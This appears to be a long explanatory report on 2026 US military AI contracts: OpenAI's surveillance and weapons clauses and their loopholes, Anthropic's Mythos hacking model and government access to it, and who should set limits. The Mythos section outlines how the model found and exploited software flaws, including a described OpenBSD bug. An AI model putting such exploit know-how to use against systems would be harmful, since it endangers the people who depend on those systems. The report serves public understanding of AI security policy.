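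*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post that relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI began negotiating the final agreement on Wednesday, February 25, and signed it that Friday evening. OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic, so it could not ask which wording Anthropic had rejected. According to the post, the text OpenAI signed contained much or all of that wording.

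Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly backed Anthropic's position, as Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes. He later called OpenAI's deal "definitely rushed". In a message quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. But OpenAI claimed that its own agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Amodei dismissed those guardrails as "safety theater" in his leaked message.

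The Pentagon signed with a company that publicly shared both of Anthropic's red lines and openly opposed the designation. It evidently tolerated such limits being stated by a supplier that had accepted "all lawful purposes". But the contract wording may not be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon also badly needed a replacement for Claude and had no quarrel with Altman like the one it had with Amodei.

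### How OpenAI meant to enforce its red lines

OpenAI announced that nobody could use its technology for:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- directing autonomous weapons systems;
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly by controlling where the models run. Under the agreement, they run only in the cloud, meaning on servers that users reach over a network, and not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI also keeps control of the safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers as acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers work with those engineers. The remaining safeguard is the contract itself.

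OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other laboratories that had relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi objected that Anthropic already had its own safety stack and engineers. Both had a point, because Anthropic did train Claude Gov to refuse some requests but could not see or stop misuse on classified networks. If OpenAI can run and update classifiers on a classified network, it has more control than Anthropic had.

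The engineers may be a weaker safeguard than they sound. A contract amendment dated February 27, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, describes their job as helping government staff set up and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. An engineer there might notice misuse, but secrecy rules could prevent the engineer from describing it to managers who lack a clearance.

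### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI published parts of the contract. The text allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The system also may not make other high-stakes decisions if the same rules require a person's approval. The contract repeats the requirement in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to test such weapon systems in realistic conditions.

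The February text requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several existing laws and directives. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", and also prohibits police work inside the United States except where the law permits it.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's store. TechRadar quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledging that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about legal surveillance that AI might make possible.

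On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences:

- Consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".
- "The Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

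OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This might be the most useful of the March changes, because those agencies are the most likely to search such data. But neither of the added sentences includes this restriction, and OpenAI has not published any contract language that does.

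### Searching Americans' location records

In an analysis that thezvi reprinted, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the amended text by imagining how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around it. One of his examples can be extended to compare the contracts. Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records from a data broker, and an analyst asks a model who in Tulsa, Oklahoma, went to a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York.

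Anthropic's original limits would very likely have prohibited this search, which goes through a whole city's records and picks people out by where they worship. Amodei gave purchased records of Americans' movements as an example of what he feared. A search for one named suspect would probably have been acceptable, since it is hardly "mass" surveillance. But neither side has published a definition of that term, and Anthropic could not have seen either search.

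A bare "any lawful use" clause permits a government office to search data without a warrant, as long as the office bought the data legally and followed the government's own privacy rules. According to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

OpenAI's February text probably also permitted monitoring with data bought from brokers. It covered only "private information", so it did not prevent the use of purchased data, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained, citing Axios. It also ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring, so almost any internal rule on who may search the data would have satisfied it.

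The March text names purchased data, so in ordinary English it prohibits the Tulsa search. In one respect it goes further than Anthropic's ban, because it does not contain the word "mass" and can protect a single person. But Carson found several ways around it:

- US intelligence law, which the clause cites, defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications. An agency could argue that analyzing records it has bought is not surveillance.
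- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time. A single search may be neither.
- The clause records what "the Department understands", which might be weaker than a plain prohibition.

The argument about "surveillance" is hard to accept because the clause expressly includes commercial data. If analyzing such data could never count as surveillance, those words would have no effect, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless. The argument about single searches is stronger. A Pentagon lawyer could accept that tracking people's phones for months is a breach and still approve the Tulsa search.

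The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Suppose the analyst is looking for foreign spies and asks for every phone that came near a foreign consulate last month. Most of the phones belong to Americans, and the model analyzes their movements as closely as anyone else's. But the analyst meant to find foreigners, so the Pentagon could say it did not intentionally monitor Americans. Without "intentionally" and "deliberate", the same search would probably breach the contract. Intelligence agencies call such collection "incidental", and Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the new AI contracts allow it.

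Carson nevertheless thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, because current law does not restrict this use of purchased data. The Pentagon's acceptance of it is surprising. By thezvi's account, Anthropic offered late in the talks to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the Pentagon also made concessions, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to analyze third-party and public data on Americans in bulk. Days later, it agreed to OpenAI's clause on purchased data. Either its lawyers thought the clause left them enough room, or officials would accept from OpenAI a limit they had refused from Anthropic.

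Neither company's limit protects people abroad. Poulson reported that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. When Poulson asked OpenAI about its ethical boundaries for US wiretaps of non-Americans, the company did not reply.

### Choosing targets for drones

In a hypothetical case that tests the weapons clause, a commander sends 50 drones to patrol a ten-kilometer square for four hours. A model on a server receives their video, determines which vehicles are enemy tanks and directs the drones to attack. Nobody approves the individual strikes.

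Anthropic's original limits prohibited this because no human takes part in the decision. Anthropic would have allowed it if an officer had to approve each tank as a target, however quickly the officer worked.

An "any lawful use" clause with no further restrictions would let the Pentagon use the AI in a lethal autonomous weapon once senior officials had approved the weapon under Directive 3000.09 or waived the review. Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using such weapons.

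OpenAI's contract permits the drones. The model does "independently direct" them, but the contract prohibits this only where some rule "requires human control", and no US law does. Pentagon policy does not require it either once officials have approved the weapon, since the commander's choice of place, time and type of target can satisfy the directive's "human judgment" standard.

If "human judgment" is a form of human control, as OpenAI's lawyers might argue, the commander's instructions would supply that control, and the result would be the same. The clause prohibits only what the Pentagon's own rules already prohibit, although breaking those rules would also breach the contract.

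OpenAI argues that the contract locks in the laws and policies in force in February 2026, so the Pentagon cannot get around it by loosening them later. This matters because President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June. The contract cites the directive by its 2023 date, and thezvi found OpenAI's argument plausible for that sentence. But the condition about human control mentions only an undated "Department policy". OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant the law as it stood at signing, but Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replies that contract law does not usually work this way.

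In July OpenAI issued principles for its national security work that come close to describing the imagined drones. OpenAI opposes systems that attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but says this does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". Under the principles, people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. OpenAI does not rule out targeting, but promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of it.

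OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies these principles to the existing Pentagon agreement and calls its February restrictions "consistent" with them. The principles match the contract but are looser than the red line, which simply ruled out directing autonomous weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the red line to The Intercept in September without mentioning an exception.

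The contracts would treat variations on the two examples as follows:

| Use | Anthropic's original limits | Bare "any lawful use" | OpenAI's amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following thousands of Americans for months with purchased data | Prohibited | Permitted within existing privacy rules | Prohibited |
| One search of a city's purchased records | Very likely prohibited | Permitted within existing privacy rules | Prohibited in ordinary English, but open to dispute |
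| A search for foreign spies that also examines many Americans' records | Unclear | Permitted within existing privacy rules | Probably permitted |
| A model that picks targets for an officer to approve | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A model that picks targets and orders attacks | Prohibited | Permitted after the Pentagon's review | Permitted by the contract after review, though OpenAI says its other safeguards would prevent it |

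### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI strongly emphasized where its models run. It wrote that the cloud deployment in its contract "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment".

Cloud-only deployment is a real obstacle for some weapons because they need a model on board. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that loses contact with its server has to find targets by itself or abandon its mission. A missile interceptor may not have time to wait for a response from a remote server.

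But a weapon's autonomy depends on whether a person takes part in the decision, not on where the computer is. The 50 drones could send pictures to a server and receive targets back while simple onboard software flew them. A delay of a few seconds would rarely matter against a parked tank. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because any such use of a large model would run in the cloud anyway.

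OpenAI's claim about cloud-only deployment is wrong as a general statement. Cloud-only deployment keeps its models off the drone itself, but it does not stop them from selecting the drone's targets. It is more useful as a way for OpenAI to detect and block such a use, which it might be able to do much as Microsoft could switch off services on its own servers. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but in its July principles it acknowledges that there are highly sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited".

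### Can OpenAI's models refuse a lawful request?

If the contract permits the drones, stopping their use would depend on OpenAI's models refusing to direct them. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the clauses it published do not include that right. thezvi reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon had both thought that, unless the contract provided otherwise, an "all lawful use" clause would make it unlawful to design safeguards that refused lawful requests. On that theory, the March amendment helps OpenAI block surveillance because it gives the company a written limit to enforce, while the weapons clause gives it much less basis for refusing to direct the drones.

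*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The document was an expanded version of the 2025 agreement. A separate paper shows that both sides signed off on an expanded version on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal. OpenAI says it had rejected the phrase and that the document was only a draft.

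The evidence about the final contract is contradictory. The Intercept had asked for signed contracts only, and the document it received was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". OpenAI may well be right about what it signed, but it acknowledges that the Pentagon proposed the phrase.

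The February 27 amendment has a section titled "System Oversight" that could settle who controls refusals, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released on Google and xAI have no such section. This difference does not show that OpenAI got better terms, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified agreements.

### The critics and OpenAI's answers

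Many critics focused on the law the contract relies on. Astral Codex Ten reported the conclusion that existing rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of those rules whenever it likes. If so, a company's promise to stay within the law commits it to very little.

OpenAI replied that its safeguards work together, so a weakness in one does not leave its red lines unprotected. It also said the talks had made clear that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan any. Like the Pentagon's assurance to Anthropic, this statement does not address surveillance that is legal. The March amendment, which deals with purchased data, addresses that gap better.

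Altman's explanations were hard to reconcile. According to thezvi, he said it was not OpenAI's place to decide what the law allows, but also that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal. To refuse such an order, OpenAI would have to interpret the Constitution for itself, which is the kind of judgment the Pentagon did not want Anthropic to make.

OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. The threat of termination became less useful after Trump's June memorandum against suppliers cutting off AI that US forces depend on. OpenAI would also have to learn of a breach before it could respond.

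Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, was more concerned that "layers of opacity" would severely hinder efforts to understand the effects of military AI in war, according to comments quoted by TechRadar. Brown, who welcomed the amendment, said that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". OpenAI partly agrees, since it now supports legislation on military AI.

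### What xAI and the other suppliers accepted

By all accounts, xAI simply accepted "all lawful use" for its Grok model. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts when the Pentagon made the announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

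Nvidia reportedly made the largest concessions. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) cites a person familiar with Nvidia's agreement, who said the company would not use usage policies or licenses to restrict the Pentagon beyond US law. Nvidia also agreed to support the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon promised to respect Americans' civil liberties, but the agreement does not clearly provide for anyone to check whether it does.

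Nvidia may have had little to lose, because it could not have monitored the Pentagon's use of its models in any case. It makes open models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. Reflection also planned to supply open models, though Warren pointed out in July that it had not yet released any model publicly.

At least one company got additional terms. Finley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* that an unnamed supplier's agreement provides for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and requires the Pentagon to use the tools in ways consistent with constitutional rights. These terms resemble Anthropic's demands, but without the agreement's text it is impossible to tell whether they add anything to existing law.

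It was also unclear whether the agreements changed much for Microsoft and Amazon, which had long done classified work. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language it had not offered Anthropic.

### OpenAI's limits since February

OpenAI's limits had no effect on the first two months of the war with Iran because its models were not yet on classified networks. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg in May that installation was still under way. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept using Claude under the restrictions it had called unworkable.

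*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's unclassified platform in August only after months of security testing. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), published on September 11, describes the first broad use of advanced models that the Pentagon had tuned for military work.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has blocked a military request, or that the Pentagon has complained about a refusal. The Pentagon may not have asked for anything that OpenAI prohibits. If it had, the dispute would probably be classified. The government also blacked out the contract section most likely to explain how the two sides should resolve such a dispute.

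## Anthropic's warning about Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

On April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after the government blacklisted Anthropic, the company warned the public that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. By April 19, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the model.

### What Anthropic said on April 7

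Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do harm, such as taking control of the computer. Anthropic worried most about this second step. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos could build the pieces of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack, which was a main reason for the cautious release.

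*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked Mythos to find a security flaw. Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. Another copy of Mythos then discarded trivial findings.

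One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they exchange so that the receiver can report which parts arrived, and OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. But it did not check where each reported range began. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that OpenBSD treated it as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed. Anthropic found this flaw and several dozen others in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

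The evidence on exploits was more alarming. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

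Outsiders could not check most of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some reports, which would let people confirm later that it had not altered them. The count of thousands relied heavily on Mythos's judgment of which flaws were serious. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

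Anthropic limited access to Mythos so that defenders would have time to fix their software before other developers had similar models. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All four supply the Pentagon, and they could join only because a judge had suspended Hegseth's ban 12 days earlier.

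### Was the warning marketing?

Some officials thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to win back the government. One told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics" and Mythos itself "to find friendly ears in the government", and that it was succeeding (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

Independent tests supported much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos, although the company had a motive to exaggerate because it was suing the government and needed allies there. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. The research group Epoch AI gathered about 15 hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was "a major advance in exploit development".

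The British test also found that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The most frightening interpretation of the April warning is therefore too strong for this model. But the finding does not undermine the case for a delay, because a model that needs some human help can still make attackers much faster.

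Software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model, which is some evidence that the warning was not just advertising. Neither point settles the question of motive, because a warning can be both accurate and good publicity.

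### The White House reopens talks

Anthropic had already been discussing Mythos's abilities with US officials when it announced the model. Co-founder Jack Clark later confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration despite the lawsuit, according to spbavarva's *Anthropic Co-Founder Confirms Briefing Trump Administration on Mythos Despite Active Lawsuit*.

On April 14 Gregory Barbaccia, the chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), emailed Cabinet departments about Mythos. The recipients included the Pentagon and the departments of Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, according to Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef*. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that OMB was setting up protections so that agencies could begin using the model.

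Barbaccia had promised less than some headlines suggested: he wrote of "potentially releasing a modified version of the model" and gave no date. By Friday, April 17, an OMB spokesperson had said that the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

That same Friday, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced in early March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Both sides called the meeting productive, and Axios reported that the next steps would probably concern departments other than the Pentagon.

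By April 29 the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation. One source told Axios the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". In *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing, said agencies seek such exceptions because they do not want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

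### Did the Pentagon use Mythos?

At least one part of the Pentagon, the NSA, almost certainly used Mythos. Two sources told Axios in April that it was doing so. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), but later reports agreed. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the agency tried the model on Microsoft software and was impressed by its speed.

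The NSA reportedly used Mythos for attack as well as defense. Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times account that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Offensive use did not contradict Anthropic's policy, because its terms for the Pentagon's suppliers already allowed offensive cyber operations. The company's public warning was about who might get the model, not about hacking as such.

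There is less evidence that other parts of the Pentagon used the model. One of Axios' sources said it was spreading within the department. Ten days later, however, Axios reported that the Pentagon was not getting the latest updates to Claude and was still working under older terms that both sides considered too restrictive.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, tried to distinguish the model from the company. After the Pentagon had signed up eight other AI suppliers, he told a conference that Anthropic would not be "a vendor to the Department of War". But he called Mythos a "national security moment" and said every part of the government had to be concerned about its abilities, according to MeriTalk. He said the government's work with Mythos involved finding and patching flaws and learning what such models could do.

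The distinction is partly reasonable. An engineer can check whether a flaw Mythos reports is real, so a government can use the model for this work without trusting its maker completely. But the Pentagon had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat that might tamper with its models. That claim is very hard to reconcile with giving the company's model and engineers a part in secret hacking operations, and the judge in California later counted the government's talks about Mythos against the designation.

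Whether NASA used Mythos is unconfirmed. Records in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show only that the agency ended at least some access to Anthropic's services around the end of February.

### Why this warning attracted the government

Anthropic's February statement and its April warning had opposite implications for a security agency. In February the company said its product was not good enough for a military use and that it would not allow that use. In April it said its product was extremely good at something that is part of the NSA's work. The April limits applied to other customers, so an agency with access gave up nothing.

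An administration official told Axios that the Pentagon objected to being told what to do. The Department of Energy did not, the official said, because "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid." An agency that wants to check its own software for bugs has no reason to object to Anthropic's two bans.

The warning does not fully explain this demand. During the February dispute, a Pentagon official had told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good". Anthropic was also telling officials about Mythos directly, so they would probably have wanted it without any public statement. The safest conclusion is that the warning did not put them off, even though some disliked Anthropic and thought it was scaring people on purpose.

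Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, took the warning as a reason to end the dispute. He said at the conference where Michael spoke that a long conflict with Anthropic could become "a massive liability for United States national security".

### Who else should get it?

The limits on access caused resentment among agencies left out. On April 21, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks and infrastructure, had no access to Mythos even though other agencies did.

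Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reported in June that several federal technology chiefs blamed the White House. According to people familiar with their complaints, the Office of the National Cyber Director had barred further dealings with Anthropic and told the chiefs almost nothing. One of these people said that many agencies "are arbitrarily blocked" while private companies use the model. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the chiefs in early May.

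But not everyone complained. Another source pointed out that agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to fix it, and that the cyber office had sometimes lobbied for wider access.

The White House also tried to limit access outside government. At the end of April it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials gave two reasons:

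- **Security.** Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos, as Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* noted. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that outsiders had got in through a contractor.
- **Computing capacity.** David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less of it than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. They feared that new users would slow down the government's own work.

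Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new participants with the government. If the officials were right, a restricted release would also have suited Anthropic for practical reasons.

The second reason shows that an agency can benefit when a company limits its other customers, because that leaves more capacity for the agency. But the warning made it harder for Anthropic to object when officials wanted a say in who could use Mythos, since Anthropic had told the government that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands.

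### How access widened

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, though the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early July the agency was using Mythos to search government code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit, according to three people cited in *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The model had reportedly found flaws in classified systems in an earlier government test (The Next Web, 2026).

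Access narrowed in June, when the export restrictions led Anthropic to shut off a newer version, Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA lost access to that version the same month, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

By June 27 the government had given Anthropic permission to restore the model to selected organizations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The approval covered more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees (Park, 2026, *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*). That was close to the total the White House had opposed two months earlier.

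On October 6 Anthropic opened a larger program, with three levels of access, that qualified security professionals can apply to join. It includes Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members were to move into it. Access to Mythos was still restricted, but security teams no longer needed to belong to a small group that Anthropic had chosen.

The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but did not make clear whether that included the NSA. In December, under the two court rulings, civilian agencies could still use Mythos and the Pentagon still could not buy it.

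## Who should decide the limits on government use

The lawsuits concerned how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and did not settle who should set those terms. The Pentagon wants the elected government to set them, through an "any lawful use" clause, while Anthropic thinks a developer may add limits of its own by contract. A third view is that Congress should decide, so that rules on surveillance and killing don't depend on private bargaining.

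### The elected government

Voters choose the president, whose appointees run the Pentagon, but they don't elect the board of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, based its argument on this difference in the only outside brief filed for the government in the D.C. Circuit. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that decisions about fighting belong to "constitutionally accountable officials" and that control of operations can't rest with "a private permission structure".

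AFPI repeated the argument after the California court ruled for Anthropic in August. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford also worries about precedent. If every contractor could forbid the uses it found immoral, the military would have to work around many different private rules, and corporate boards would end up shaping military doctrine.

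These are good arguments, but officials are accountable only if voters can find out what they do. The Pentagon's use of AI on classified networks is secret, and Senator Warren had to ask for the text of its contracts. Congress also did not vote on the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth imposed by a department order in January. The clause has some democratic authority because an elected president appointed Hegseth, but it has less than a statute would.

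Supporters of the clause also say that the law already prevents the abuses Anthropic feared. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argued that "all lawful purposes" gave Anthropic its protections on paper, since the government considers mass surveillance of Americans illegal. The piece added, incorrectly, that Pentagon policy disavows weapons that fire without human involvement. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after a review.

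The claim about surveillance depends on what counts as lawful, and agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a D.C. Circuit brief, submitted with the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. They also argued that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protections narrowly and that existing protections are hard to enforce.

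Agencies can also be wrong about the law for a long time. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, and the government maintained that a statute allowed it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015, in a lawsuit the ACLU had brought, that the statute did not. A supplier bound by "any lawful use" would have had little ground to object before the ruling, because the agency's lawyers had approved the program.

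### Is a limit set in advance a veto?

A veto is normally the power to stop a particular decision when someone proposes it. A contractual limit differs because both sides know it beforehand and the seller takes no part in later decisions. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch Claude off, so an officer who thought a search complied with the contract could run it.

The difference shrinks when the wording is vague. An officer who can't tell whether a search of one city's phone records counts as "mass" surveillance can go ahead and risk a breach, or ask Anthropic. If the officer asks and has to wait for the answer, Anthropic has something very close to a veto. Emil Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed having the Pentagon call the company for an exception, an arrangement that could also fairly be called a veto.

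A precise limit that the Pentagon interprets itself does not give the seller a veto in this sense, but the seller can still threaten to leave. Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on its technology creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is true, but a supplier that has accepted every government term can also go bankrupt or retire a model. The Pentagon can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier and writing a long transition period into the contract.

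AFPI also gets the order of events wrong when it describes a company that embeds itself and then reserves a veto. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the free-speech group filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others, points out that Anthropic's limits applied from the start of its contract. The Pentagon later changed its mind, which it was entitled to do, since a customer may need different terms once it relies on a product. But it could not fairly complain that Anthropic had surprised it with the limits.

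### Missiles, fighter jets and software licenses

Wildeford notes that Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon which targets to hit with its missiles, and that Lockheed Martin does not choose missions for its aircraft. The comparison is fair within limits. Arms makers know that their buyer intends to use the weapons in war, and they do not normally make exceptions for uses they consider immoral.

Defense contractors that never comment on a mission still restrict the Pentagon in other ways. For example, the Pentagon has had trouble getting the technical data it needs to maintain the F-35, a fighter jet that Lockheed builds, which can affect how many of the jets are fit to fly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the problem.

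Commercial software is a closer comparison, because Anthropic developed Claude for the general market. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to prefer commercial products, and agencies often accept the seller's standard license as far as federal law allows. These licenses usually limit things like copying and the number of users, but some also mention dangerous uses. Sun Microsystems' license for Java, for example, stated that the software was not designed or intended for operating nuclear facilities.

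Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons on reliability grounds resembles that warning. Its objection to domestic surveillance has much less precedent, because ordinary software licenses rarely forbid a government from doing something legal on the grounds that it is undemocratic.

Four technology trade associations defended the seller's freedom to negotiate. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement about commercial terms into a security finding, endangering decades-old contracting practices. It warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. This is a strong argument against the sanctions, but it gives the Pentagon no reason to accept Anthropic's terms, since buying from another company would respect the same freedom.

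The government's own lawyers have weakened the comparison with missiles. At a hearing in July, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If they are right, the Pentagon has more reason than usual to want a supplier it trusts and to listen when the supplier says what the model can't do.

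### The developer

A developer usually has the best evidence of how its model fails, which gives some authority to its objections about reliability but not to its objections of principle. Anthropic's engineers know more than Pentagon officials about Claude's errors, but they know no more than other citizens about how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Even on reliability their knowledge is incomplete, because the military knows more about combat conditions and about what it would lose by waiting for a better system.

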